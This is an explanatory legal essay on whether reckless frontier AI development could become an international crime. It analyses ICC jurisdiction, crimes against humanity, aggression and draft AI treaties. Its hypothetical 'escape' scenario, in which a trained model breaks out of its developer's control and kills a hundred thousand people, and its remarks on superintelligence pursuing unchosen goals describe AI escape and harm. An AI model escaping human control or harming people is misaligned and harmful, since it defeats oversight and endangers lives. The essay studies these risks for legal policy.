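# Could dangerous frontier AI development become an international crime?

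## What would it mean for AI development to be an international crime?

An international crime is conduct for which international law itself makes individuals criminally liable. For example, an official who organises a genocide commits an international crime even if national law permits it. The International Criminal Court in The Hague (the Court) is the permanent court for such crimes. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the Court, defines the crimes it can try.

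No treaty or court treats building dangerous AI as an international crime. The question arises because many AI researchers, and the heads of some AI companies, think the most capable systems could kill a large part of humanity or escape human control. Some of them want a treaty to stop the development of such systems, and that treaty would need a way to deal with people who continue anyway.

### A broken treaty, a broken law and an international crime

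People who call for reckless AI development to be "illegal under international law" may mean any of three things, which differ in who would be held responsible and where.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs. If both governments signed and one then quietly let a laboratory exceed the limit, the wrongdoer would be the state. The other members could respond with sanctions and visa bans or, under the draft, disrupt the project itself, but nobody would go to prison for the breach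 itself.

States may owe duties of this sort even without an AI treaty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) derive one from the right to life in human rights law, read together with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay where harm could be serious and irreversible. Lawyers still dispute the exact legal force of that principle. Even if the argument succeeds, the duty falls on governments, so a state that left its AI companies unregulated would be in breach of it, but the companies' chief executives would not.

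National law can bind companies and the people in them, but only as far as each legislature has the power and will to act. Under the European Union's AI Act, which works like national law across the bloc, regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for AI practices that the Act bans. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so it never took effect.

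A treaty can require countries to make an act a crime under their own laws without making it an international crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, requires each member to make it a crime for private people to make such weapons. A chemist who does so in Lyon is guilty under French law and would be tried in a French court. An AI treaty could work the same way, and many developers might face prison under national laws as a result.

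International law holds individuals directly liable for international crimes. The judges who tried the Nazi leadership at Nuremberg reasoned in 1946 that individuals, not abstract entities, commit these crimes, and that international law can be enforced only by punishing those individuals. A government therefore cannot make the conduct lawful by licensing it, ordering it or repealing its own statute against it. If reckless AI development were an international crime, a permit from Washington or Beijing would be no defence, which is much of the idea's appeal.

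One event can involve all of these wrongs. When an army uses poison gas, its state breaks a treaty, the soldiers probably break their own military code, and they and their commanders commit a war crime.

### How the Court works

The Allied tribunal at Nuremberg closed when its work was done, as did the tribunals that the United Nations set up in the 1990s for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Role of the International Criminal Court (ICC)* traces the push for a permanent court to a 1989 request from Trinidad and Tobago, which wanted somewhere to try drug traffickers. The states that met in Rome in 1998 left drug trafficking out of the court's jurisdiction, and the treaty they adopted came into force on 1 July 2002.

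The Court can try four crimes, usually known as the core crimes:

- Genocide covers killing and certain other acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.
- Crimes against humanity are murder, enslavement, torture and similar acts, as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.
- War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of war, such as deliberate attacks on civilians.
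- Aggression is the planning, preparation, launching or waging of a manifestly illegal war by someone who controls a state's political or military action.

The Court can try only individuals, not companies or states. In a case over an AI project, prosecutors could charge a chief executive, a head of research or a minister. The maximum sentence is ordinarily 30 years, with life imprisonment for the gravest cases.

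The Court is also limited by the rule of complementarity, under which it acts only where national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so. If British prosecutors genuinely investigated the director of a London laboratory and decided not to bring charges, the Court normally could not pursue the case.

A case can begin in three ways. A member state (a country that has joined the Rome Statute) can refer a situation to the Court's prosecutor. The prosecutor can open an investigation without a referral if a panel of judges agrees. The United Nations Security Council can also refer a situation, even in a country that has not joined the Court, as it did with Darfur, Sudan, in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The prosecutor's office is weak at present because the post of prosecutor has been vacant since Karim Khan's removal in July 2026.

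The Council's referral power matters because it reaches states that have not joined the Court. Without a referral, the Court generally can act only if the suspect is a member state's national or the crime took place on a member's territory. Territorial jurisdiction can cover foreigners. DW, the German broadcaster, notes that Americans could face prosecution over crimes on the territory of member states, and that the Court has issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, whose countries have not joined. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council referral, including one over their own laboratories.

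### Which leading AI states have joined

Some of the states that matter most for AI are members of the International Criminal Court, but the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models, are not.

| State | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Member since 2002 |
| France | Member since 2002 |
| Germany | Member since 2002 |
| Canada | Member since 2002 |
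| South Korea | Member since 2003 |
| Japan | Member since 2007 |
| United States | Signed in 2000, never ratified |
| Russia | Signed in 2000, never ratified |
| Israel | Signed in 2000, never ratified |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed in 2000, never ratified |
| China | Never signed |
| India | Never signed |

The United States, Israel and Russia signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court but did not ratify it, so they are not members, and all three have since told the United Nations that they do not intend to join. Some member states do have AI laboratories. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Mistral is in Paris.

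The ICC's *Rome Statute and other agreements* lists 125 member states, including Palestine, but the total will soon fall because several are leaving. In July 2026 the US State Department began a campaign to "dismantle" the Court and urged other governments to help. In October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States put financial sanctions on the Court itself. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, counted five states withdrawing by September: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad. The Pacific island state of Naoero, formerly Nauru, came next. Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC as world leaders rally behind court* (2026) reports that it was the only country to answer President Trump's call at the United Nations that month to leave the Court. Tajikistan gave notice of withdrawal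 on 20 November.

A withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice, so all seven states are still members. Niger will be the first to leave, in June 2027. A state can also cancel its notice, as Hungary did in May 2026, days before its 2025 notice would have taken effect. None of the seven is home to a leading AI developer, so their departure would hardly change the Court's reach over the people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

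### What counts as dangerous development

The possible crime, dangerous frontier AI development, would be training frontier models, or doing research towards stronger ones, when that work is thought to risk mass death or humans losing control. The danger comes from making the system, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a concrete version might look like. It sets legal limits by the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be forbidden, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Because better methods can make a model stronger without more computing, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, exceeded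 the 10²⁴ ceiling, taking roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train respectively. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling cautiously because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

Their fear comes from how AI models are made. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers or set those goals by hand. A system far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not choose, might remove humans as an obstacle or destroy them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

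Druzin and colleagues point out that there is no scientific consensus on how likely that is, and that most experts who raise the alarm call the risk unclear, not high. But the estimates are not negligible, and some come from the developers. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. Statements like that would make a defence harder, since criminal courts give great weight to what the accused knew.

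Using AI to commit an existing crime is a separate matter and requires no new offence. An officer who has an AI targeting system pick out civilians and then orders strikes on them commits a war crime, just as if a clerk had drawn up the list. The policy institute Chatham House treats criminal responsibility as clear where people intentionally use AI to torture, persecute or attack civilians.

Suppose a company starts a training run many times larger than any before it, hoping the resulting model will take over the company's research. Its chief executive has publicly put the chance of disaster at one in ten. The run finishes, the company sells the model, and nobody is hurt. Since there was no attack and nobody intended harm, any crime here would have to consist of taking the risk.

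Chatham House works through a case between these two. An operator has a few moments to approve a list of computer networks that an AI program has identified as military, and cannot check how the program reached its answer. One of the networks turns out to be civilian. The operator is probably not guilty of attacking civilian objects, because the Rome Statute normally requires "intent and knowledge" and the operator neither intended nor foresaw that result. The example concerns people who use AI in an attack, not people who build it. Still, it is reasonable to infer that developers who fear a disaster would be at least as hard to convict under the existing crimes.

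Poison gas is a precedent for treating use and development differently. Using it in war is a war crime that the International Criminal Court can try, but manufacturing it is not a core crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the punishment of manufacturers to national courts.

### Three routes to a crime

Few people have raised the idea that AI development could be an international crime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested that dangerous development might be one. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce proposes the Court as a model for enforcing an AI treaty but doubts that states would ever give the Court power over AI developers. Anyone who wants to make the case has to build most of it from the Rome Statute's text, past judgments and the history of other crimes.

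Two of the possible ways to prosecute dangerous AI development would use crimes that the International Criminal Court can already try. Reckless development might count as a crime against humanity, if a court accepted that exposing all civilians to the risk of death is a widespread or systematic attack on them. A government's pursuit of overwhelming AI power might count as preparation for aggression, a charge that would apply to political and military leaders but not to most engineers.

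The remaining route is to create a new crime. Member states could do this by amending the Rome Statute through the Assembly of States Parties. Prosecutors would then not have to stretch existing definitions, but the new crime would not cover training runs completed before the amendment took effect. Under the principle of legality, courts cannot punish people for conduct that the law did not clearly define as a crime when it took place.

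## Is reckless AI development already a crime against humanity?

A company that recklessly endangers millions of lives without causing harm has not committed a crime against humanity, and it probably would not have committed one even if those people died. A prosecutor would have to prove every element of the crime in Article 7 of the Rome Statute. How the article applies to AI is mostly an inference from the Statute's text and the International Criminal Court's decisions in other cases.

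Two hypothetical cases show the difficulties. In the first, a company trains a model that its leaders think could kill millions of people, and no one is harmed. In the second, the same company trains the same model, but the model escapes the company's control and kills a hundred thousand people.

### The elements of the crime

Under Article 7 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), a listed act such as murder is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" and the accused knows of the attack. The article defines an attack as a course of conduct that involves committing such acts multiple times and follows from "a State or organizational policy to commit such attack".

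The judges also use a companion text, the Elements of Crimes (United Nations, *Corte penale internazionale*, 2000), which lists the facts a prosecutor must prove for each offence.

| Element | What a prosecutor must prove | Lucky run | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed act | A killing, or another act on the list | Missing | Probably present |
| Widespread or systematic | Large scale, or an organised pattern | Missing | Present, because of the scale |
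| Directed against civilians | Civilians are the main target | Missing | Missing |
| Policy | A state or organisation promotes or encourages the attack | Missing | Missing |
| Knowledge | The accused knows of the attack or means to further it | Missing | Missing, at least until the killing starts |

### Why the lucky run fails at once

If reckless AI development happens to harm no one, nobody has committed any of the acts listed as crimes against humanity. Murder and extermination both require deaths. Extermination covers mass killing, including by depriving people of food or medicine in order to destroy part of a population.

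The last entry on the list, "other inhumane acts", is the most flexible. It covers conduct similar in character to the other entries, but the perpetrator must have inflicted great suffering or serious injury to someone's body or health. A training run that harms no one does not meet this requirement. Worry about a technology is also far less severe than the suffering that torture or enslavement causes, so a prosecutor would struggle to argue that living under a threat of extinction is a serious enough mental injury. The Statute also covers only people who cause such harm intentionally.

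A charge of attempted murder would not work either, because a company that hopes its model will be safe is not trying to kill anyone. The Court can punish attempts, but only when a person tries to commit the crime and fails for reasons outside their control.

National law often deals with this problem by creating a separate offence, but Article 7 contains no equivalent. For example, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone is still guilty, because legislatures have made drunk driving itself a crime.

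### Did the company kill anyone in the escape?

The escape kills people, so it is easier to identify an act listed as a crime against humanity. In the Elements of Crimes, "killed" is interchangeable with "caused death", and the victims would be alive without the training run.

The use of an AI system to kill affects who is criminally liable, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) treats an AI system as an instrument, so a person who deliberately uses one to kill is the killer, just as if they had pulled a trigger. The link between a person and the deaths is weaker when a system acts on its own in ways that nobody foresaw. Some scholars call this a "hard AI crime", meaning a harm that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act. Coco also describes a "problem of many hands", in which hundreds of engineers,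 managers and suppliers contribute to a model and it is hard to identify the one who caused the deaths.

Recklessness also does not meet the Court's usual standard of intent and knowledge, so a murder charge would probably fail if the company feared an escape but did not expect one. Even if a prosecutor overcame that problem, the killings would have to be part of an attack on civilians.

### An attack directed against civilians

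The fullest guide to these elements is a decision by the International Criminal Court (2010) on Kenya, where violence after the December 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people. In March 2010, the court's judges voted two to one to let the prosecutor investigate.

The judges' decision would help a prosecutor on the question of scale in the escape scenario. An attack need not be military, and it can be either widespread or systematic. A widespread attack is usually a series of acts, but the judges accepted that it could also be the "singular effect of an inhumane act of extraordinary magnitude". A hundred thousand deaths from one model would surely count.

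The requirement that the attack be "directed against" civilians is the greater obstacle. The judges held that civilians must be the "primary object" of the attack, not merely an "incidental victim". The company in the escape scenario wanted a product to sell or a lead over its rivals. It was not targeting anyone, so the people who died were incidental victims.

The Kenyan evidence shows attackers aiming at civilians. In Naivasha and Nairobi, they reportedly went door to door to find members of the Luo community and other non-Kikuyus. In the Rift Valley, some attackers marked their own houses so that raiders would know to attack the others. An AI laboratory's records would contain no similar evidence of aiming at civilians.

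If the escaped model hunts people down, however, it is attacking civilians in the everyday sense. Coco reports that most scholars reject the idea that an AI system could itself be criminally responsible. The "human behind the machine" would then be the developers, who did not want the attack. To convict them under Article 7, a prosecutor would have to show that the attack was in some sense theirs.

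A murder charge would be much stronger if the company learned that its model was killing people and kept it running. Coco notes that people can commit a crime by omission if they have a duty to stop a system, realise that it is causing unlawful harm and deliberately leave it on. Whether the killing had become an attack directed against civilians could still be disputed, because the company might only be trying to protect its income.

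### Can a company be an "organisation" with a policy to attack?

A company could conceivably be behind a crime against humanity even though it does not govern a country or command an army, because the Statute refers to a "State or organizational policy" and does not define an organisation. The judges in the Kenya case had to define the term, because much of the violence came from loose networks of politicians, businessmen and local leaders.

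The two judges in the majority held that a group needs no link to a state. Rather than its formal status, they asked whether the group "has the capability to perform acts which infringe on basic human values", a test that Hansen (2011) describes as a new threshold. They listed some considerations that could help a court decide:

- whether the group has a responsible command or an established hierarchy
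- whether it has the means to carry out a widespread or systematic attack on civilians
- whether it controls part of a state's territory
- whether crime against civilians is one of its main purposes
- whether it has expressed an intention to attack civilians
- whether it belongs to a larger group that meets some of these criteria

A group does not have to meet all of the majority's criteria to count as an organisation. An AI company has a hierarchy, and one that controls a model able to kill millions arguably has the means. It does not control territory, and crime is not its purpose. The test could therefore cover a frontier AI company, although no court has considered the question.

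Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented, arguing that an organisation under Article 7 must share some characteristics of a state, such as a common purpose over a long period, a hierarchy with some kind of policy level, and the power to impose its policy on members and punish them. A criminal gang or a mob would not qualify. Large companies have several of these features, since they last for decades and can dismiss staff who disobey. But a private firm that governs nobody would probably not resemble a state closely enough to qualify.

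Kaul's deeper concern was that blurring the line between crimes against humanity and ordinary crimes, which national courts can try, would widen the Court's reach "almost indefinitely" and leave it "hopelessly overstretched". A contributor to the law blog Opinio Juris admitted to being halfway convinced in *A Powerful Dissenting Opinion on the ICC’s Decision to Authorize an Investigation* (2010). Later judges were less convinced. When the Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga in 2014, the trial judges did not require an organisation to resemble a state.

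A prosecutor who won this argument would still have to prove that the organisation had a policy of attacking civilians. Under the Elements of Crimes, the state or organisation must "actively promote or encourage" the attack. A company that decides to train a model despite the danger has a policy of taking a risk, which is different from promoting or encouraging an attack.

A policy does not have to be written down, because judges can infer one from how people behaved. In the Kenya case, they relied on reports of meetings where leaders discussed evicting the Kikuyu community and arranged the money to do it. Young men reportedly received weapons, cash and instructions. For the company in the escape scenario, the equivalent evidence might be minutes of a meeting where executives weighed the chance of a disaster and approved the run anyway. Those minutes would be damning, but they would not show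 a plan to kill anyone.

A government's failure to regulate its AI companies also does not by itself amount to a policy of attacking civilians, even if the government knew of the warnings. A footnote in the Elements of Crimes allows a deliberate failure to act to count as a policy only in exceptional circumstances, when the failure is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack", and judges may not infer a policy from inaction alone.

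Some international courts have not required this element. The appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in 2002 that the law governing their cases did not require a policy, but their tribunal's statute did not mention one and the Rome Statute does. Removing the policy requirement would not be enough to convict anyone over the escape, because the attack would still have to be directed against civilians. The draft convention on crimes against humanity, which is meant for national courts, would not help much either, since it borrows the Rome Statute's definition.

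### What the company's leaders knew

Heads of AI companies have acknowledged the dangers of their work. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In most criminal trials, a statement like that would be strong evidence that the defendant knew of the danger.

Altman's remark is weaker evidence under Article 7, which requires that the accused knew their conduct was part of an attack on civilians, or intended it to be. They need not have known every detail of the plan. The remark shows awareness of a danger, but there was no attack to know about when the training run took place. Only someone who kept the model running after the killing began could have had the required knowledge, and only if a court accepted that the killing was legally an attack.

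### The case for a wider reading

The best argument for stretching Article 7 starts from the open-ended words "other inhumane acts". The drafters included them because nobody can foresee every form that cruelty will take. David Crane, the founding chief prosecutor of the UN-backed Special Court for Sierra Leone, has used the phrase to bring a new charge. He described the method to Shinge in the 2026 interview *‘When a state decides it can’t win, it begins to punish civilians’*.

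No tribunal's statute listed forced marriage as a crime against humanity, so the Sierra Leone prosecutors charged it under "other inhumane acts", and the appeal judges accepted the charge. Crane proposes using the same category to charge "Mass Destruction", the wrecking of a country's civilian infrastructure to punish its people. Crane sees "other inhumane acts" as a way for prosecutors to adapt to circumstances that a court's founders did not foresee.

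Building a machine that might kill everyone is such a circumstance. Crane does not apply the idea to AI developers, but a prosecutor could use it to charge the makers of the escaped model with a new inhumane act, such as exposing humanity to extinction. The prosecutor could add that judges must read a treaty in light of its purpose. The preamble to the Rome Statute refers to crimes that "threaten the peace, security and well-being of the world", and it would be strange if a court with that mission could try people for a village massacre but not for the deaths of millions.

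This argument has some force, but "other inhumane acts" only adds to the list of acts. The crime still requires an attack, a civilian target and a policy. Those requirements were not in doubt in Sierra Leone, where armed groups forced women and girls into marriage while attacking civilians. Crane's Mass Destruction also involves an "intent to destroy", which AI companies lack. The argument from purpose can support a narrower reading too, which Kaul reached by applying the same rule of treaty interpretation. The Elements of Crimes weigh against a bold reading, since they call for strict construction of Article 7.

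The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has come closest to proposing that Article 7 should cover AI developers. Its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website carries a draft treaty with commentary. In a one-sentence footnote, the institute suggests that treaty members "may wish to explore expanding the concept of crimes against humanity" to cover researchers who deliberately seek to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth".

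The footnote proposes a change to the law rather than describing current law, since the concept would not need expanding if it already covered these researchers.

The scope of the expanded crime is also unclear. If "at the expense of" means that the researcher expects people to die, very few would be guilty, because most AI researchers believe their work will do good. If it includes researchers who accept a serious risk, it could cover much of the industry. Even Elon Musk, who has called AI a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", has indicated that he is developing it because others would do so without him. The footnote does not settle which meaning applies, and the draft treaty relies on each country to punish its own researchers.

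### What happened when people tried

People have already asked the Court to treat dangerous policies as crimes against humanity. None of the following attempts concerned AI, but they are the closest real cases to the lucky run and the escape.

The best-known example is the campaign against Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bolsonaro held large rallies without a mask, promoted a drug that did not work against the virus, cast doubt on vaccines and delayed buying them. The Brazilian Report (2021) describes how an association of Brazilian lawyers complained to the Court in April 2020, arguing that Bolsonaro had put the population's lives at risk. The Court rejected the complaint because the accusations did not fit the Statute's definitions of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

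Other complaints followed. In 2020 a contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, concluded that one of them did not meet the threshold for a crime against humanity. The contributor argued for treating Brazil's failure as a matter of human rights, for which the state would be responsible. In 2021, however, a Brazilian Senate inquiry accused Bolsonaro of nine offences linked to the pandemic, including crimes against humanity. A group of senators took the matter to the Court in February 2022, according to MercoPress (2022). The Court has not announced an investigation.

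In Brazil's own courts, Bolsonaro's critics could rely on offences closer to the conduct they objected to, because Brazilian law, unlike the Rome Statute, has a crime of endangering people. One association accused him of "causing danger to life and health", among other things, and complained that federal prosecutors were doing nothing. According to the Brazilian Report (2023), Supreme Court judge Luís Roberto Barroso accepted the prosecutors' reply that they had opened preliminary investigations.

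Bolivia brought the Court a case with a more direct link between conduct and deaths. In August 2020, protesters blocked roads across the country for days. The Bolivian government alleged that they had deliberately kept oxygen and other medical supplies from patients, and that more than 40 people had died as a result. According to the International Criminal Court, the government called this murder and other inhumane acts, two of the listed crimes that a prosecutor would use in the escape scenario. *ICC prosecutor not to investigate Evo for 2020 road blockades in Bolivia* (MercoPress, 2022) reports that the Court's prosecutor found the case did not meet the criteria for an investigation, even though people had died and the roadblocks were deliberate.

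Venezuela asked the Court in 2020 to examine American economic sanctions, which it blamed for murder, deportation and persecution. In 2026, according to JusticeInfo's *ICC prosecutor shelves probe into US sanctions on Venezuela*, the prosecutor's office found "no reasonable basis" to believe that anyone had committed crimes within the Court's jurisdiction. Governments choose sanctions knowing that they may hurt ordinary people, so the case helps show how the office treats harm from a policy with another aim.

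Environmental complaints have got no further. In October 2021, the campaign group AllRise asked the prosecutor to investigate Bolsonaro over deforestation in the Amazon. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, lists the request as pending, and a case summary in the University of Victoria's *The Planet vs Bolsonaro* gives no result. Anyone can send the prosecutor such a request, but doing so does not start a case.

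Fossil fuels are, if anything, a harder fit for crimes against humanity. Mackintosh, in *Can Ecocide Save the Planet?*, explains that the Court's crimes nearly always require harm to people, while the harm from emissions is gradual, comes from a whole economic system, and is difficult to attribute to individuals. Mackintosh sketches a new crime of making very large contributions to greenhouse gas emissions, rather than stretching Article 7 to cover oil executives. A prosecutor would not have to trace particular deaths to particular emissions. Anyone drafting a crime for AI would face much the same choice between stretching Article 7 and creating a new crime.

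A company that builds a lethal model is closer to the cause of death than Bolsonaro, who did not create the virus. But the company's aim is no more hostile than the Brazilian government's was, and the Court declined to act in Brazil even though people were already dying.

### Developers who help others commit atrocities

The law deals much better with developers who knowingly help other people commit crimes against humanity. Coco gives the example of a software engineer at a state intelligence agency who programs a social media algorithm to promote posts inciting violence against an ethnic minority, knowing that this will worsen the persecution. Mobs then attack the group. This case has a civilian target and human attackers, and if the state is behind the campaign, it also has a policy. The engineer could be guilty of instigating the crimes without meeting the people who carried them out.

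Other developers supply tools that their customers use to commit violence. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must normally act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. This requirement protects a supplier who knows what a customer is doing but cares only about being paid. Some other international tribunals have required only knowledge. Coco gives the example of an intelligence officer who oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and who knows how others could misuse it. The government later uses the results to detain members of one group. Whether the officer is guilty of assisting the crime depends on which rule applies.

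Another part of Article 25 avoids the purpose requirement. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit the crime. Suppose a company sells police a surveillance system and its engineers learn that police are using it to round up a minority. If the engineers go on maintaining the system, they could fall under this rule even if they do not want the persecution. A contribution can count even if it took place far away and long before the crime.

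All of these rules apply only when the accused contributed to a crime committed by humans. Coco concludes that if a fully autonomous system does the killing alone, there is no crime for anyone to have assisted. The engineer who tuned the hate-speech algorithm is therefore easier to convict than the makers of the escaped model, even if the model kills many times more people.

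## Could a state's pursuit of decisive AI superiority count as preparing aggression?

A government that builds overwhelmingly powerful AI and never attacks anyone does not commit the crime of aggression, even if it wanted dominance from the start. The crime covers leaders who prepare an illegal attack, but only if the attack then takes place. Bombing another country's AI data centres, however, could be aggression.

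A rival might view an AI race as preparation for war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave the country without a working nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence directed them. But Rendall and colleagues note that the fear alone could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches skilled people at most mental tasks.

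As with crimes against humanity, the answer is an inference from the Rome Statute's text and older cases.

### What the crime covers

Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute defines the crime of aggression as the "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" of an act of aggression by someone who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. The act must also manifestly violate the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. The Charter bans states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

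A state commits the act of aggression, and its leaders commit the crime through their part in it. The act is a use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence. Article 8 bis lists seven forms, which come from a 1974 resolution of the UN General Assembly:

- invading, attacking, occupying or forcibly annexing another state's territory
- bombarding that territory or using any weapons against it
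- blockading another state's ports or coasts
- attacking another state's armed forces
- using troops stationed in a host country in breach of the host's terms, or keeping them there after the agreement ends
- letting another state use one's territory to attack a third state
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to carry out similarly serious attacks

All seven acts on the list involve armed force, and neither building a weapon nor training an AI model is among them. According to crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression*, only the most serious forms of illegal force between states qualify, so a border skirmish might violate the UN Charter without making anyone criminally liable for aggression.

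A state with far better AI than its rivals might never need to fight, because it could win concessions through economic pressure or threats they could not answer. Article 8 bis does not cover this conduct because it requires a state to use force, not merely threaten it.

The Nuremberg judges drew a similar line in the case of Franz von Papen, Hitler's envoy to Vienna, who used intrigue and bullying to bring about Austria's union with Germany. They acquitted him because prosecutors had not proved that he took part in planning an aggressive war, according to the United Nations' *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003). The judges wrote that the tribunal's charter did not punish "offences against political morality, however bad these may be".

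### Preparation without an attack

An arms race alone does not count as preparing aggression. Preparation is a way of taking part in an attack that happens, and the Elements of Crimes require a prosecutor to prove that the act of aggression "was committed". A defence minister who draws up invasion plans and stockpiles missiles but then abandons the idea is not guilty.

The rule still covers some people who were far from the fighting. An official who spent years planning an invasion and resigned a month before it began could be guilty once the troops crossed the border. But prosecutors can bring the charge only after the attack, so it can't be used to stop a dangerous AI project in time.

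A charge of attempted aggression is unlikely to cover AI development, because the Court can punish an attempt only when the accused has taken a substantial step that begins to carry out the crime. Firing missiles that the other side's defences destroy in flight might qualify, if judges accept that leaders can be guilty of attempted aggression at all. Training a model that could one day guide those missiles comes much too early to qualify.

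Preparation probably also has to be for a particular attack. The Nuremberg judges did not clearly separate planning from preparation, and scholars have found little guidance in the post-war judgments on what either word means. Some commentators conclude that the crime of planning covers only work towards a specific operation. If the same is true of preparation, a programme meant to make a country generally stronger than its rivals would not count, even if a later government used the technology in an illegal war.

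### What courts have said about building weapons

International law leaves states largely free to arm themselves. The clearest statement of this comes from a case at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states and is separate from the International Criminal Court. Nicaragua sued the United States there in the 1980s for supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had justified its actions partly by calling Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and proof of aggressive intent.

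The International Court of Justice (1986) declined to assess that complaint, holding that no rules limit any state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise".

The judgment implies that, at least under the law on armaments, a state that has not agreed to limits on AI training may train models of any size. This inference is fairly safe because AI, unlike most weapons, has many peaceful uses. The Security Council can impose limits on a particular country, as it did on Iraq's weapons in 1991, but the United States and China could veto any limits on themselves. Nobody is guilty of aggression unless a state has broken the Charter, so a lawful build-up cannot be prosecuted as aggression.

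The Nuremberg tribunal considered individual guilt for rearmament when it tried Hjalmar Schacht, who ran Germany's central bank and, from 1934 to 1937, its economics ministry. Schacht financed rearmament through the bank and told Hitler in 1935 that everything else should come second to it. The judges called him "a central figure" in the programme but held that "rearmament of itself is not criminal" under the tribunal's charter. To convict him, prosecutors had to show that he rearmed Germany as part of the Nazi plans for aggressive war.

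Schacht argued that his aim was a strong, independent Germany that other countries would treat as an equal. The judges noted that someone who knew German finance so well was in a good position to see that the economic policy made sense only as preparation for war. But they acquitted him because they were not sure beyond reasonable doubt that he knew of the plans to attack.

Walther Funk later held the same two posts, and the tribunal convicted him of crimes against peace, as aggression was then called. The difference was the evidence linking him to specific wars. Funk wrote to Hitler in 1939 that the plans for financing the war were complete. Before the invasion of the Soviet Union, he also took part in planning that included printing rouble notes in Germany as occupation money.

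Building the weapons was not enough either. Karl Dönitz built and trained the German submarine fleet, but the judges found no proof that he knew of the plans for war, and they convicted him of waging aggressive war but not of preparing it. Albert Speer, who took over arms production after the wars had begun, was acquitted of aggression, though not of other crimes. The judges said his factories had helped the war effort in the same way that other businesses do.

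The head of a national AI programme could use Schacht's defence today, arguing that building up a state's strength is not a crime unless it is part of a plan for aggressive war. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which expresses a wish to lead but does not mention attacking anyone. A prosecutor would need evidence more like that against Funk, who helped plan the printing of rouble notes for use in occupied Soviet territory before Germany invaded.

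### When an AI programme could be part of the crime

Suppose a president orders a programme to build a system that can track every submarine and missile launcher belonging to a nuclear-armed neighbour. At a minuted meeting, the president, the defence minister and the head of the programme agree to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces as soon as the system is accurate enough. Two years later the system passes its tests and the state launches its missiles, although the neighbour has not attacked and is not about to.

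This strike would almost certainly be aggression. The state used weapons against another's territory and attacked its armed forces, on a scale that makes the violation manifest. The AI programme would count as preparation because its purpose was this strike. The defence minister could be guilty even if they left office before the strike, and so could the head of the programme if they had enough power over the government's decisions.

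Under the Elements of Crimes, the accused would need to have known the facts that made the strike illegal, such as that the neighbour was not attacking, but would not need to have known that it was illegal. A leader therefore could not escape conviction by producing a favourable memo from a government lawyer.

If the president cancels the strike the night before, nobody is guilty of aggression, even though the programme and the minutes are unchanged. If the programme began as general research and only a later government turned it into a weapon for the strike, the people who started it would be in Schacht's position.

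### Would a cyberattack count?

AI might also let a state do great damage through computer networks alone. Article 8 bis does not mention cyber operations. The closest item on its list is "the use of any weapons" against another state's territory, and judges would have to decide whether malicious code is a weapon and whether using it is armed force.

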